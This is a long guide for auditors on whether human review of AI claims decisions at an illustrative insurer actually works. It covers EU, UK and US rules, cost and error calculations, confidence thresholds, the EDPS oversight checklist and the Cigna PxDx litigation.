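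According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), a human reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An adjuster who only clicks "approve" therefore doesn't turn an automated decision into a human one. The paper also describes the SCHUFA judgment of December 7, 2023, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies on it decisively. If an insurer refuses every claim with a high fraud score from a vendor, the score may fall under Article 22 even though an adjuster signs the letter. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22, but auditors should check the amount and grounds in the regulator's decision before citing the fine.

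The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Its rules on automated decisions, fully in force since February 5, 2026, allow companies to make many significant decisions without human involvement. Companies must tell customers about those decisions and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describing this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Tighter limits apply to health data and other sensitive categories. An insurer may therefore need to involve a person in a house-fire claim that includes medical records, even if it can automate a burst-pipe claim.

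The UK rules apply when a decision has "no meaningful human involvement", which the Act barely defines. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance from March 31, and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on November 13. The statutory code is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. In a draft impact assessment, ICO (2026) reports evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

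The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk (summarized in DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, 2026). Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice anomalies, override outputs and interrupt operation. Article 26 requires organizations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most high-risk systems, neither article requires a person to approve each decision.

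In July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so it probably doesn't cover the household claims system.

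The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of US state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. Each state decides whether to issue it. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written program of governance and controls, and how strict those controls are should depend partly on how much humans are involved in the final decision. The bulletin does not require a person to review every claim. State laws against unfair claims practices still apply whether a person or a system made the decision.

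From July 1, 2027, California's SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 30, 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, using the underlying data or other evidence such as work product or witness interviews. If that person can't confirm the output, the employer may not use it. Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty.

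National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law leaves "primarily relies" undefined. An earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The law doesn't cover insurance claims, but it could affect a California insurer that uses AI to score its adjusters and dismisses those with the lowest scores. The law's corroboration standard is worth copying elsewhere because it requires the reviewer to find support for the output, not just have no objection to it.

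Legal duties also limit the insurer's choice of review. If it sends 10,000 claims to adjusters, the system alone decides the other 40,000. Under EU and UK law, any refusal among those 40,000 that significantly affects the customer is a solely automated decision, however rarely the system is wrong. The insurer must either send such refusals to a person or meet the conditions for deciding without one, which include giving customers a working way to reach a person.

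### Is the risk above tolerance without review?

Without review, the system makes an estimated 250 serious errors a year. Suppose the board has raised the limit from 100 to 150 because it will now also cover serious errors that reviewers create by overriding correct decisions. The estimate is above both limits, so the insurer needs another control. An auditor should check that the board approved the new limit before anyone calculated what review could achieve, because the routing arrangement considered below would leave 110 of the AI's own errors, more than the old limit allowed.

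If the estimate were 120 and its upper bound 300, the insurer could not tell whether the risk was within tolerance and should treat it as above tolerance until a larger sample shows otherwise.

Each listed decision needs its own judgement about whether a human should review it, and how. The outcome letters, which a clerk already sends, probably need no further review. Common-cause failures also need a separate judgement, because a control that removes half of the ordinary errors may do nothing about an update that causes 1,000 wrong refusals.

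### Could a reviewer see the error in time?

Most controls either prevent errors or detect them afterwards. Radical Compliance's *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop* points out that reviewing an AI decision before it takes effect has to do both, and asks whether this is one control or two in quick succession. Auditors should test detection and prevention separately, since either can fail alone. An adjuster reviewing a claim refusal may have time to stop it but not notice that a surveyor's report is missing, or may notice only after the letter has gone out.

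The insurer's three scenarios give different answers:

- **Misread clause.** An adjuster who sees the policy wording and the plumber's report can recognize the mistake. She can also prevent the harm if the refusal waits for her.
- **Missing evidence.** The adjuster can't see the error in the AI's summary, though she might if she had the full file.
- **Wrongly closed claims.** Nobody can step in once the agent has started, so a person would have to approve the whole batch beforehand.

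AEPD gives similar examples of decisions that take effect too quickly for a person to intervene, such as whether someone may board a flight or enter an event. If the law requires human review but the reviewer could not see the error or act in time, adding a reviewer is not enough. The organization has to slow the process down, give the reviewer more information, or stop using AI for that decision.

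### Would another control do better?

Human review is expensive, and for some errors a simpler control works better.

| Control | How the insurer could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The agent stops after closing five claims in an hour | Harm below the limit still happens |
| Rule-based check | The system can't refuse a claim if its summary lists fewer documents than the file contains | It finds only faults that someone has thought of |
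| Second model | Claims on which two models disagree go to an adjuster | Both models may make the same mistake |
| Delay before action | Refusals wait three days before they go out | It finds nothing by itself, and customers wait longer |
| No AI | Adjusters decide all subsidence claims | It costs more, and adjusters make mistakes too |

The hard limit is clearly the best choice for the agent. It would have stopped the agent after five wrong closures instead of 400, at almost no cost. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects organizations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and set approval thresholds in proportion to the risk. The ICO also mentions restricted access, limits on tool use and human approval of high-risk actions as emerging approaches.

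The document check works well for catching a missing surveyor's report because a computer counts attachments more reliably than a tired adjuster does. It would not detect a summary that lists the report but misstates its conclusion. A delay is useful only if something checks for errors during it. If refusals for gradual damage suddenly double on Monday and someone investigates by Wednesday, a three-day hold means the first wrong letters have not yet gone out. The insurer could hold only the refusals and pay accepted claims at once.

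COSO tells organizations to ask, before assessing risk, whether generative AI is the right tool, since conventional automation or traditional machine learning is sometimes more reliable. The question is worth asking again when a system needs constant correction. DLA Piper similarly warns that human oversight should not become "a permanent workaround for an unsuitable system".

### Why a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes

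Using a second model to check the first appears inexpensive, and fatigue doesn't affect its performance. Suppose the second model wrongly disagrees with 5% of the first model's correct decisions, producing about 2,500 false alarms a year. If its mistakes were independent of the first model's, it would miss only 5% of the 250 claims that the first model got seriously wrong and flag about 240. If adjusters then caught 80% of the flagged errors, about 65 serious errors a year would remain, including the few the adjusters created. Their reviews would cost only about $40,000.

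But the two models' mistakes are probably related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying the second model from another vendor therefore does less to prevent shared errors than it appears to.

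The 60% figure can't be applied to claims decisions, because two models that can only accept or refuse a claim always agree when both are wrong. The insurer needs to know how often the second model is wrong on the claims that the first one got wrong. If that share is 80% instead of 5%, the second model flags only 50 of the 250 errors, and about 215 serious errors remain after review. The adjusters would have almost the same number of claims to check, so the insurer couldn't detect the difference from the size of their queue.

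To measure it, the insurer can run the second model on every claim the first is known to have decided wrongly and count how many it flags. Three errors from a sample of 600 are too few, so the insurer will need to add errors from complaints and earlier samples. It should also look for causes outside the models. Two unrelated models will both misjudge a claim if the same scanner cut off the second page or the policy library lacks this year's wording.

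For this method, COSO calls for independent AI models or deterministic benchmark algorithms, meaning fixed calculations that always give the same answer for the same input. For water damage, a simple rule might flag any claim refused as a gradual leak when the plumber's report contains the word "burst". The check is crude but unlikely to fail in the same way as a language model.

### Four forms of human review

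| Form | When a person acts | What it does best | Does a person take part in the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every decision | Before each decision takes effect | Catches visible errors of any kind | Yes, if the review is meaningful |
| Routing of selected decisions | Before the selected ones take effect | Concentrates effort where errors are common | Only in the selected ones |
| Sampling afterwards | After the decisions take effect | Measures the error rate and finds repeated faults | No |
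| Monitoring with power to stop | When a pattern appears | Shortens a common-cause failure | No |

Sampling decisions afterwards corrects very few errors directly. The insurer's 600 re-decided claims included only 3 of an estimated 250 serious errors. But the same effort can give an early warning if adjusters re-decide 12 claims every week instead of 50 at the end of the month. While the system misreads the water-damage clause, about 200 of its 960 weekly decisions are wrong. A random sample of 12 has a 94% chance of including at least one of these errors in the first week and a 75% chance of including two or more. The weekly check takes about eight hours, and it works only if someone compares the errors and can halt refusals under the clause.

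Monitoring tracks totals rather than individual files. Refusals for gradual damage would rise sharply after the bad update, and an automatic alert could show this within days, but monitoring would not catch the isolated wrong refusal of an $18,000 claim. Most organizations will therefore need more than one form of review. The insurer could sensibly route risky claims to human reviewers, sample the rest weekly and monitor refusals by policy clause.

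COSO lists five approaches to validating AI outputs, which it describes as emerging practice:

1. **Human-in-the-loop review**, which ranges from redoing all of the AI's work to sampling exceptions according to risk.
2. **Performance testing** on prepared cases, including unusual ones.
3. **Multi-model validation**, the comparison described above.
4. **Data analytics monitoring** for anomalies and gradual changes, with alert levels set according to risk.
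5. **Third-party validation**, in which an outsider reviews or certifies the system.

COSO says the right combination depends on the risks, the purpose of the control, the system's complexity and the other controls in place. Performance tests and outside certificates give information about the system in general but don't stop a particular wrong decision, such as a mistaken refusal, so an organization that relies on them alone has no control over individual decisions.

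The form of review also affects how much evidence the insurer has to keep. If the insurer applied COSO's financial-reporting test of reliance to its claims, approving a claim based on the AI's summary alone would count as relying on the AI and require the full evidence. Redoing the work on some or all claims might require less, so a quick approval may save less effort than it seems to.

### What review costs and what it prevents

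The insurer can now compare reviewing all 50,000 claims with routing 10,000 of them to adjusters. Assume that each review costs $15, that adjusters catch 80% of the serious errors in the claims they review, and that they wrongly override 0.2% of correct decisions. Assume also that the 10,000 routed claims contain 70% of the serious errors, or 175 of the 250. For simplicity, every wrong override counts as a serious error, and every serious error costs $8,000.

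| | No review | Review all 50,000 | Route 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors that no adjuster sees | 250 | 0 | 75 |
| AI errors that adjusters miss | 0 | 50 | 35 |
| Correct decisions that adjusters make wrong | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| **Serious errors left** | **250** | **150** | **130** |
| Cost of review | $0 | $750,000 | $150,000 |
| Losses prevented | $0 | $800,000 | $960,000 |

Routing leaves fewer errors than reviewing every claim, at a fifth of the cost. Reviewing the other 40,000 claims would cost another $600,000, catch 60 errors and create about 80. Decisions on those claims are so rarely wrong that adjusters would introduce more errors than they fix, unless their wrong-override rate is below about 0.15%.

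The break-even catch rate is the rate at which the losses prevented equal the cost of review. To break even, the insurer has to prevent enough errors to pay for the reviews and also make up for the errors that reviewers create:

Review all: ($750,000 ÷ $8,000 + 99.5) ÷ 250 ≈ 77%

Route 10,000: ($150,000 ÷ $8,000 + 19.7) ÷ 175 ≈ 22%

Review can pay for itself and still leave more serious errors than the tolerance allows. To leave no more than 150, adjusters need a catch rate of about 68% with routing and 80% with full review. If their catch rate were only about 45%, like that of the very experienced mammogram readers, routing would still pay for itself but would leave about 190 errors. Full review would leave nearly 240, so the insurer would spend $750,000 a year to prevent about a dozen errors.

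The 80% catch rate is an assumption, and its plausibility depends partly on the cost of a review. If an adjuster costs $45 an hour, $15 pays for 20 minutes of review, half the time an independent decision takes. The insurer should not use a catch rate measured in 40-minute reviews to justify 20-minute ones.

The number of errors is also uncertain. At the upper bound of 640 a year, routing leaves about 300 serious errors and full review leaves about 230, both well above the tolerance. The insurer therefore needs a larger sample before it relies on either arrangement. If the other assumptions hold, a random sample of 3,000 claims with no more than 10 serious errors would be enough. The upper bound would then be about 280 errors a year, and routing would leave about 145. But at the current estimated error rate of 0.5%, 3,000 claims would contain about 15 serious errors, so the insurer should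 not count on passing this test.

### Setting and validating a confidence threshold

The calculation works only if the routing rule really does put 70% of the errors into a fifth of the claims. Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each decision, and a common rule sends everything below a threshold to a person. COSO describes an accounting agent that posts entries by itself only when its confidence is above a "validated threshold" and no policy exception applies. The example doesn't explain how to validate a threshold. The insurer could do it like this:

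1. Collect claims for which adjusters have established the right answer, along with the score the system gave each one at the time. The sample should again include extra risky claims, weighted to their real share.
2. Sort the claims by score and check that errors become more common as the score falls. If they don't, the score is useless for routing. A score of 0.95 does not mean that 95% of such decisions are right unless the data show it.
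3. Choose a threshold at which the errors above it, the errors adjusters are likely to miss below it and the errors they are likely to create add up to less than the tolerance.
4. Test that threshold on a new random sample of claims that score above it.
5. Repeat the test for important groups, such as large claims and water damage, since a good overall result can hide one type of claim on which the system is confidently wrong.

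Suppose the fourth step covers 2,000 high-scoring claims and finds 4 serious errors. That is a rate of 0.2%, or 80 errors a year among the 40,000 unrouted claims, which is close to the 75 in the calculation. But the upper bound on the rate is about 0.46%, or roughly 180 errors a year, which exceeds the whole tolerance. Routing has a margin of only 20 errors, and confirming that by sampling would take many thousands of reviews, so the insurer would do better to widen the margin. If the document check and similar rules removed half of the errors in unrouted claims, routing would leave about 90 errors.

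A confidence threshold gives little protection against a common-cause failure. A model that has begun to misread the exclusion may assign high confidence to every wrong refusal, and none of those claims would reach an adjuster. The insurer should add rules that don't depend on the score, such as sending all refusals above $10,000 to an adjuster, and keep sampling high-confidence claims.

The threshold also needs protection from people who benefit from changing it. A manager who is short of staff could shrink the review queue by lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80. In COSO's example, any change requires approval from several people, logged evidence and checking a sample afterwards to confirm accuracy. COSO also recommends separating the people who configure AI settings from those who approve or review the outputs, and simulating routing changes before they go live.

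### A person's claim to a human decision

One objection to this approach is that it treats human review only as a way to reduce errors. A family may feel entitled to have a person consider its claim even if the refusal is correct, and a count of wrong decisions doesn't measure that. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), suggests that human discretion may protect human dignity. It argues that the more a responsible decision depends on human insight, experience or intuition, the less suitable it is for an algorithm alone. Supporters of California's law made a similar case. In a press release from Senator McNerney's office, one urged the governor to protect "the dignity of work".

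Defenders of the cost calculation can reply that it is used to choose only among arrangements that already meet the legal duties and the tolerance, so no saving can justify breaching either. A board that accepts the argument from dignity can add its own constraint, such as requiring an adjuster to speak to the customer before any refusal above $10,000 goes out. If that means 1,000 calls a year at $30 each, the rule costs $30,000 a year, and the insurer then looks for the cheapest arrangement that complies with it.

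This only partly answers the objection, because people set the tolerance with costs in mind. If the law doesn't cover dignity and the board never discusses it, no rule will protect it. But the objection is also a weak argument for having adjusters approve every decision, because an adjuster who approves a refusal in 30 seconds from a summary has not listened to the family.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens itself warns that human decisions are not always better or more transparent, and that reviewers have biases too. In one of its examples, an intermediary working for insurers tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favor too often. A customer gains little from that kind of human involvement. She would probably be better served by an adjuster she can phone, who will listen to her and can reverse the refusal, than by a check she never hears about.

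## Checking whether the review is set up so that it can work

Suppose the insurer chooses the routing arrangement, in which adjusters check 10,000 of the 50,000 claims before those decisions take effect. The insurer's figures are still illustrative. Before anyone measures how many errors the adjusters catch, an auditor should test the design of the review by asking whether it could stop the errors identified in the risk assessment if every adjuster performed it exactly as written.

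To check whether the review can catch errors, the auditor needs the written procedure and the list of failure scenarios. For each scenario, she imagines a diligent adjuster who follows every step and does nothing more, and looks for the step at which that adjuster would discover the error. Each scenario needs its own conclusion, because a procedure may have a step that reveals a misread water-damage clause but none that reveals a missing surveyor's report.

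Experienced adjusters sometimes make up for a poorly designed review. For example, an adjuster who distrusts summaries may open the original file in another program without being told to. The auditor should record this as a personal habit, not as part of the control, because it stops when she is away.

### Four things a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person's oversight of a system is effective if and only if it meets four conditions. The last column applies them to the insurer.

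| Condition | Meaning | How the insurer's review could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer can change the outcome | She changes a refusal to a payment, but an overnight update restores the refusal |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the case, the risk and what she can do about it | Her screen leaves out the customer's photographs |
| Self-control | She can keep her attention on the task, decide freely and act on her decision | She is in her ninth hour of nearly identical refusals |
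| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent the harm, while giving other interests their due | Her bonus depends on how many refusals she approves |

The overnight update makes the adjuster's override what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", an action that only seems to make a difference. Their examples include a stop button that doesn't work.

They also argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. This helps an auditor decide who should answer for a finding. If the screen hides the photographs, the head of claims has to fix the screen, and disciplining the adjuster who approved the refusal would be unfair and useless. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in the adjuster's position "moral crumple zones" because they take the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*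 (2025) explains the term. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

The four conditions come from a conceptual argument, not an experiment, and the paper doesn't estimate how many flawed decisions a review that meets them would catch. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because the answer varies by use. An auditor can use the conditions to reject a design, but needs to test the adjusters' actual work before concluding that a design is good enough.

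### Twelve mistaken assumptions

In the same paper, from September 2025, the EDPS describes 12 assumptions that often lead organizations to expect too much of human oversight. Two are about the technology:

- The system will operate only under the conditions that its designers expected.
- It will hand unusual cases to a person.

Seven are about people and systems working together:

- Automation doesn't influence human judgment.
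- A decision is not automated if a person supervises the system.
- Reviewers have the authority to decide.
- People and machines do better together.
- Reviewers have a workable way to override the system.
- Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a system's defects.

The remaining three are about the reviewers themselves:

- They know what to do.
- They are able to do it.
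- Their intentions fit the role.

The EDPS illustrates each assumption with a real case or a study. The examples show that the assumptions can fail but not how often, so an auditor should treat the list as a set of questions. For example, if the insurer's business case states that "unclear claims go to an adjuster", the auditor can ask which rule sends them there and what happens to an unclear claim with a high confidence score.

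The EDPS also restates the four conditions, but replaces self-control with "agency", the reviewer's ability to override the system when appropriate. Agency overlaps heavily with causal power, and an auditor who used only this version could forget to ask about fatigue and boredom. The EDPS covers working hours and review time elsewhere in the paper.

### Audit steps and the evidence to collect

In May 2026 the EDPS turned its advice into the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which has about 40 items that EU institutions can use to assess their own oversight. According to its disclaimer, the checklist is not a formal compliance test. For an auditor, a ticked box is only a statement by management, so the table pairs each audit step with evidence that would support or contradict that statement.

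| Audit step | Related items in the EDPS checklist | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one claim from input to outcome | Staff can trace each decision to its grounds | The record at every stage, with times and the person or system that acted |
| Watch an adjuster use her own screen | Override buttons are easy to reach, and real operators have tested the interface | Screenshots, and the number of clicks needed to agree and to disagree |
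| Compare the facts she can see with those the AI used | None | The AI's input log, the index of the claims file and a list of what her screen shows |
| Find out who may change thresholds | Staff reassess the oversight procedure whenever the system changes | Access rights exported from the system, and the last five changes with their approvals |
| Read the targets and bonus rules | Management receives measures of oversight, such as the error detection rate | The bonus plan, the team's dashboard and recent appraisals |
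| Ask what happened to the last person who stopped a decision | Reviewers can pause the whole system without reprisal | The log entry, a private interview and the final outcome of the claim |
| Calculate the time for each review | Reviewers have a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during reviews | Staff schedules, leave records and the number of claims in the queue |

For the first step, the auditor should choose a real claim that resembles one of the listed errors, such as a refusal for gradual water damage, and follow it from the customer's email to the letter or payment. This tests an override only if an adjuster happened to change the decision, so the auditor should also ask an adjuster to reverse a refusal in a test copy of the system, and check the next day that the letter and payment match her decision.

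The second step has to be done at an adjuster's desk. A vendor's demonstration usually shows a tidy claim on a large monitor to someone with full access rights, whereas the adjuster may have a smaller screen and no permission to open attachments. The auditor should also note what the adjuster has to do to override a decision. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers may leave a wrong decision alone if they have to file a report after each override and doubt that they could justify it.

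The EDPS checklist has no item for the third step, although the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem it addresses in 1983. She pointed out that organizations automate a task because the machine does it better, and then ask a person to check the machine. An adjuster who has only the information the AI had is in that position. The auditor should list the facts the adjuster has but the AI does not, such as the customer's earlier claims, and ask which errors in the risk assessment these facts could reveal.

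The written policy may require three approvals to change a threshold, while the system lets anyone with a manager's account change it. The auditor therefore needs the access list from the system itself.

Performance targets can override a written procedure. If the procedure gives adjusters 15 minutes per claim but they must complete 50 claims in a seven-hour day, they have only 8.4 minutes for each. According to the EDPS, performance targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict when one person has two roles. An adjuster who reviews refusals and is also responsible for the department's claims budget has a reason not to overturn a wrong refusal.

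Auditors often learn more by asking who last stopped a decision than by reading the policy on authority. In Poland, public employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. An auditor who read only the rules would have concluded that the advisers had enough authority.

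One person's experience can't show how managers usually react, and a new system may have no such case, so the auditor can ask for a drill. In the drill, an adjuster who suspects the system is misreading a clause tries to stop it from refusing claims under that clause. If she has to open a ticket with the vendor and wait two days, the system will process about 275 more claims in the meantime.

### Whether reviewers have enough time

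The insurer's procedure allows 15 minutes for each of the 10,000 routed claims:

10,000 × 15 minutes = 2,500 hours a year.

The $15 that the insurer budgeted for each review pays for 20 minutes of an adjuster's time, and about 15 of those remain after leave, training and meetings. The budget is therefore adequate for this procedure. But suppose the auditor finds that the claims department has assigned only one adjuster, who has 1,600 hours a year for reviews:

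1,600 hours × 60 ÷ 10,000 = 9.6 minutes for each claim.

The insurer can tell from a staff schedule, before testing any reviews, that the adjuster can't perform the review as written on every claim. If she takes the full 15 minutes, she will complete 6,400 reviews, and the procedure must specify what happens to the other 3,600 claims. If those claims wait, the backlog will grow by about 70 a week. If they go out without a review, she will see about 112 of the 175 serious errors in the routed claims, assuming the errors are spread evenly. Even if she catches the assumed 80% of those, about 160 of the AI's 250 errors will remain. Her own wrong overrides will add about 13, bringing the total to 173, which exceeds the tolerance of 150.

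A second adjuster would raise the average to 19.2 minutes. But if a storm doubled the number of claims in a week, the two adjusters would again have only 9.6 minutes per file, and damaged roofs and wet walls would make the files harder to judge. The auditor should repeat the calculation for the busiest month and for a week when one adjuster is away. The insurer could plan for such weeks by borrowing adjusters from another team or letting less urgent claims wait.

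The 15-minute allowance needs evidence too. The simplest check is to time an experienced adjuster as she performs every written step on 20 routed claims. Suppose most take 12 minutes but those with two surveyors' reports take 30. The average may still be close to 15, but an adjuster with a daily target will be tempted to rush the long files, which are often the expensive ones. It would be better to give those claims a separate allowance.

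The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. If the insurer adds a second review for its 1,000 refusals above $10,000, it needs another 250 hours of adjusters' time. The second adjuster should decide without seeing the first one's answer.

The auditor should not accept a plan to close the gap by having adjusters work faster unless someone shows which steps they will skip. It would be more honest for the insurer to narrow the routing rule to the 6,400 riskiest claims. That would probably miss fewer errors than skipping 3,600 claims at random, but the insurer would have to validate the new threshold.

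### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

A well-known dispute about review time involves PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a process at the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a Cigna algorithm checked each treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which the company accepted it. Former employees said that when a patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

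The doctors also received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. If the reports are accurate, the doctors had the authority to decide but no realistic chance to learn the facts of a case, and the company was tracking their speed.

The list mattered more than the doctors' signatures. In 2014 Cigna added a nerve test to it after estimating that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Auditors should therefore examine who changes such a list and why, as well as how doctors review the denials.

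ProPublica described the tool as an algorithm, but matching codes against a list doesn't require machine learning. Cigna denies that it uses AI or even an algorithm, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. The case is therefore evidence about how a company can set up human review, but not about how often AI makes mistakes. The documents also don't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. In at least one Cigna case, a company doctor upheld the denial of a $350 blood test on appeal, and an independent reviewer later found that the test had been necessary. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal PxDx denials.

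Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. In a press release on July 27, 2023, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments to clinicians for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. AIS Health's *Facing Lawsuit, Cigna Defends Claims-Review Algorithm* adds that, according to the release, PxDx pays the "vast majority" of claims automatically and, because the review follows the treatment, nobody loses care. Even if both claims are true, they don't settle whether a doctor properly considered each denial, and a denial leaves the patient with the bill.

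Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to determine whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using PxDx. On March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument and allowed part of the case to proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) quotes him as saying that the plan's wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage, he was deciding whether the patients had a plausible legal claim, not whether their allegations were true.

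In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California also found that three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx because Cigna had not used it on their claims. Cigna's evidence was that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these patients had none. Any organization needs a similar record so that it can tell which customers to contact after finding a fault in its review.

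The case is still open, with trial set for November 30, 2027. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which also mentions a similar class action in Connecticut. On October 30, two remaining plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

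### Signs that the design has already failed

With some defects, even a perfect adjuster could not stop the error. An auditor who finds one of these doesn't need months of override and timing data to report it:

- The decision takes effect before the review, and nobody can reverse the harm.
- The system ignores or undoes the reviewer's change.
- The reviewer can't open the document that would reveal the error.
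- The routing rule never sends that kind of error to a person.
- The written steps take longer than the time available, and unreviewed decisions go out anyway.
- The procedure consists of "review and approve", with no standard for what to compare or when to change the decision.

Other findings are strong warnings but don't prove that the review can't work. They include a button that approves 50 claims at once, a bonus for speed, a threshold that one manager can change alone, and reviewers who can't remember anyone stopping a decision. A conscientious adjuster might still catch most errors in such an office, so these findings should lead to a fix and a closer operating test.

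Very frequent overrides can also signal a problem, but with the AI system itself. The EDPS advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. It gives no number for "frequent", so the insurer should set one in advance.

If a defect in the review makes a listed error impossible to catch, the insurer can't count the review as a control over that error. The risk register therefore still includes all of the roughly 60 wrongful refusals a year caused by missing evidence, even if the same adjusters prove good at spotting misread clauses. The fix may be as small as a link to the full claims file and a written requirement that the adjuster open it. The auditor would then repeat the walkthrough with a claim that has a second surveyor's report, and check that 15 minutes is still enough to read it.

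## Testing whether reviewers catch errors in practice

Even with a sound design, the insurer's adjusters may miss serious errors, so the auditor next has to test whether they catch them. Suppose the insurer has fixed its review screen and now has two adjusters checking the 10,000 routed claims a year. On these illustrative figures, those claims should contain about 175 of the system's 250 serious errors, or one in 57 claims.

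### What 40 signatures show

The usual audit test begins with a random sample of completed reviews. The auditor draws 40 and checks that each has an adjuster's signature and a date earlier than the customer's letter. All 40 pass. The calculation for a clean sample then gives

(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 7%.

With 95% confidence, fewer than about 7% of the year's reviews lack a signature. This matters because a review that nobody performed can't catch anything. But the result doesn't measure the catch rate, and it would be the same if the adjusters had signed every refusal without reading it. Former Cigna employees described doctors signing refusals this way.

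Rereading the same 40 files wouldn't help much, because at a rate of one serious error in 57 claims, there is about an even chance that none of the 40 contains one. The auditor would then have no errors to use in checking whether the adjusters catch them.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion article, warns insurers against presenting the percentage of decisions they review as proof of control. In its example, AI raises a team's output from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week with the same number of reviewers, and the organization can still point to a documented review process. The article also reports that 12 states were piloting an NAIC tool for examining insurers' AI systems as of March 2026, so a US insurer may soon have to explain to an examiner how it knows its review works. A better standard of evidence, proposed in GovInsider's *If your AI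 risk register says 'human review', send it back*, is whether reviewers catch realistic failures under their normal working conditions.

### Re-deciding claims that adjusters have reviewed

The insurer can test its reviewers with the same blind method that it used to measure the AI's error rate:

1. Draw a random sample of reviewed claims, including those on which the adjuster agreed with the AI.
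2. Give the independent adjuster the file as it stood at the time of the review, with both earlier decisions removed.
3. Compare the three decisions and have a second independent adjuster settle every disagreement.
4. Count the AI errors that the reviewer corrected, the AI errors she missed, and the correct decisions she changed into wrong ones.

The file needs to include any facts the reviewer learned by phone, or a correct override based on one of them may look wrong.

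This test uses real errors and real reviews, so the team doesn't need to ask whether the test cases are realistic. Its weakness is that it finds few errors. Re-deciding a sample of 600 reviewed claims takes 400 hours, and the sample would contain only about 10 serious AI errors. If the reviewers had corrected 6 of those 10, the catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 31% to 83%.

Re-deciding every override takes less time and is more informative. If the adjusters changed 120 decisions during the year, checking whether those changes were right takes 80 hours. The insurer then has a full count of its wrong overrides, most of which a random sample would miss. It still can't calculate the catch rate, because the errors the adjusters missed are among the 9,880 decisions they approved.

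### Re-deciding claims that no adjuster saw

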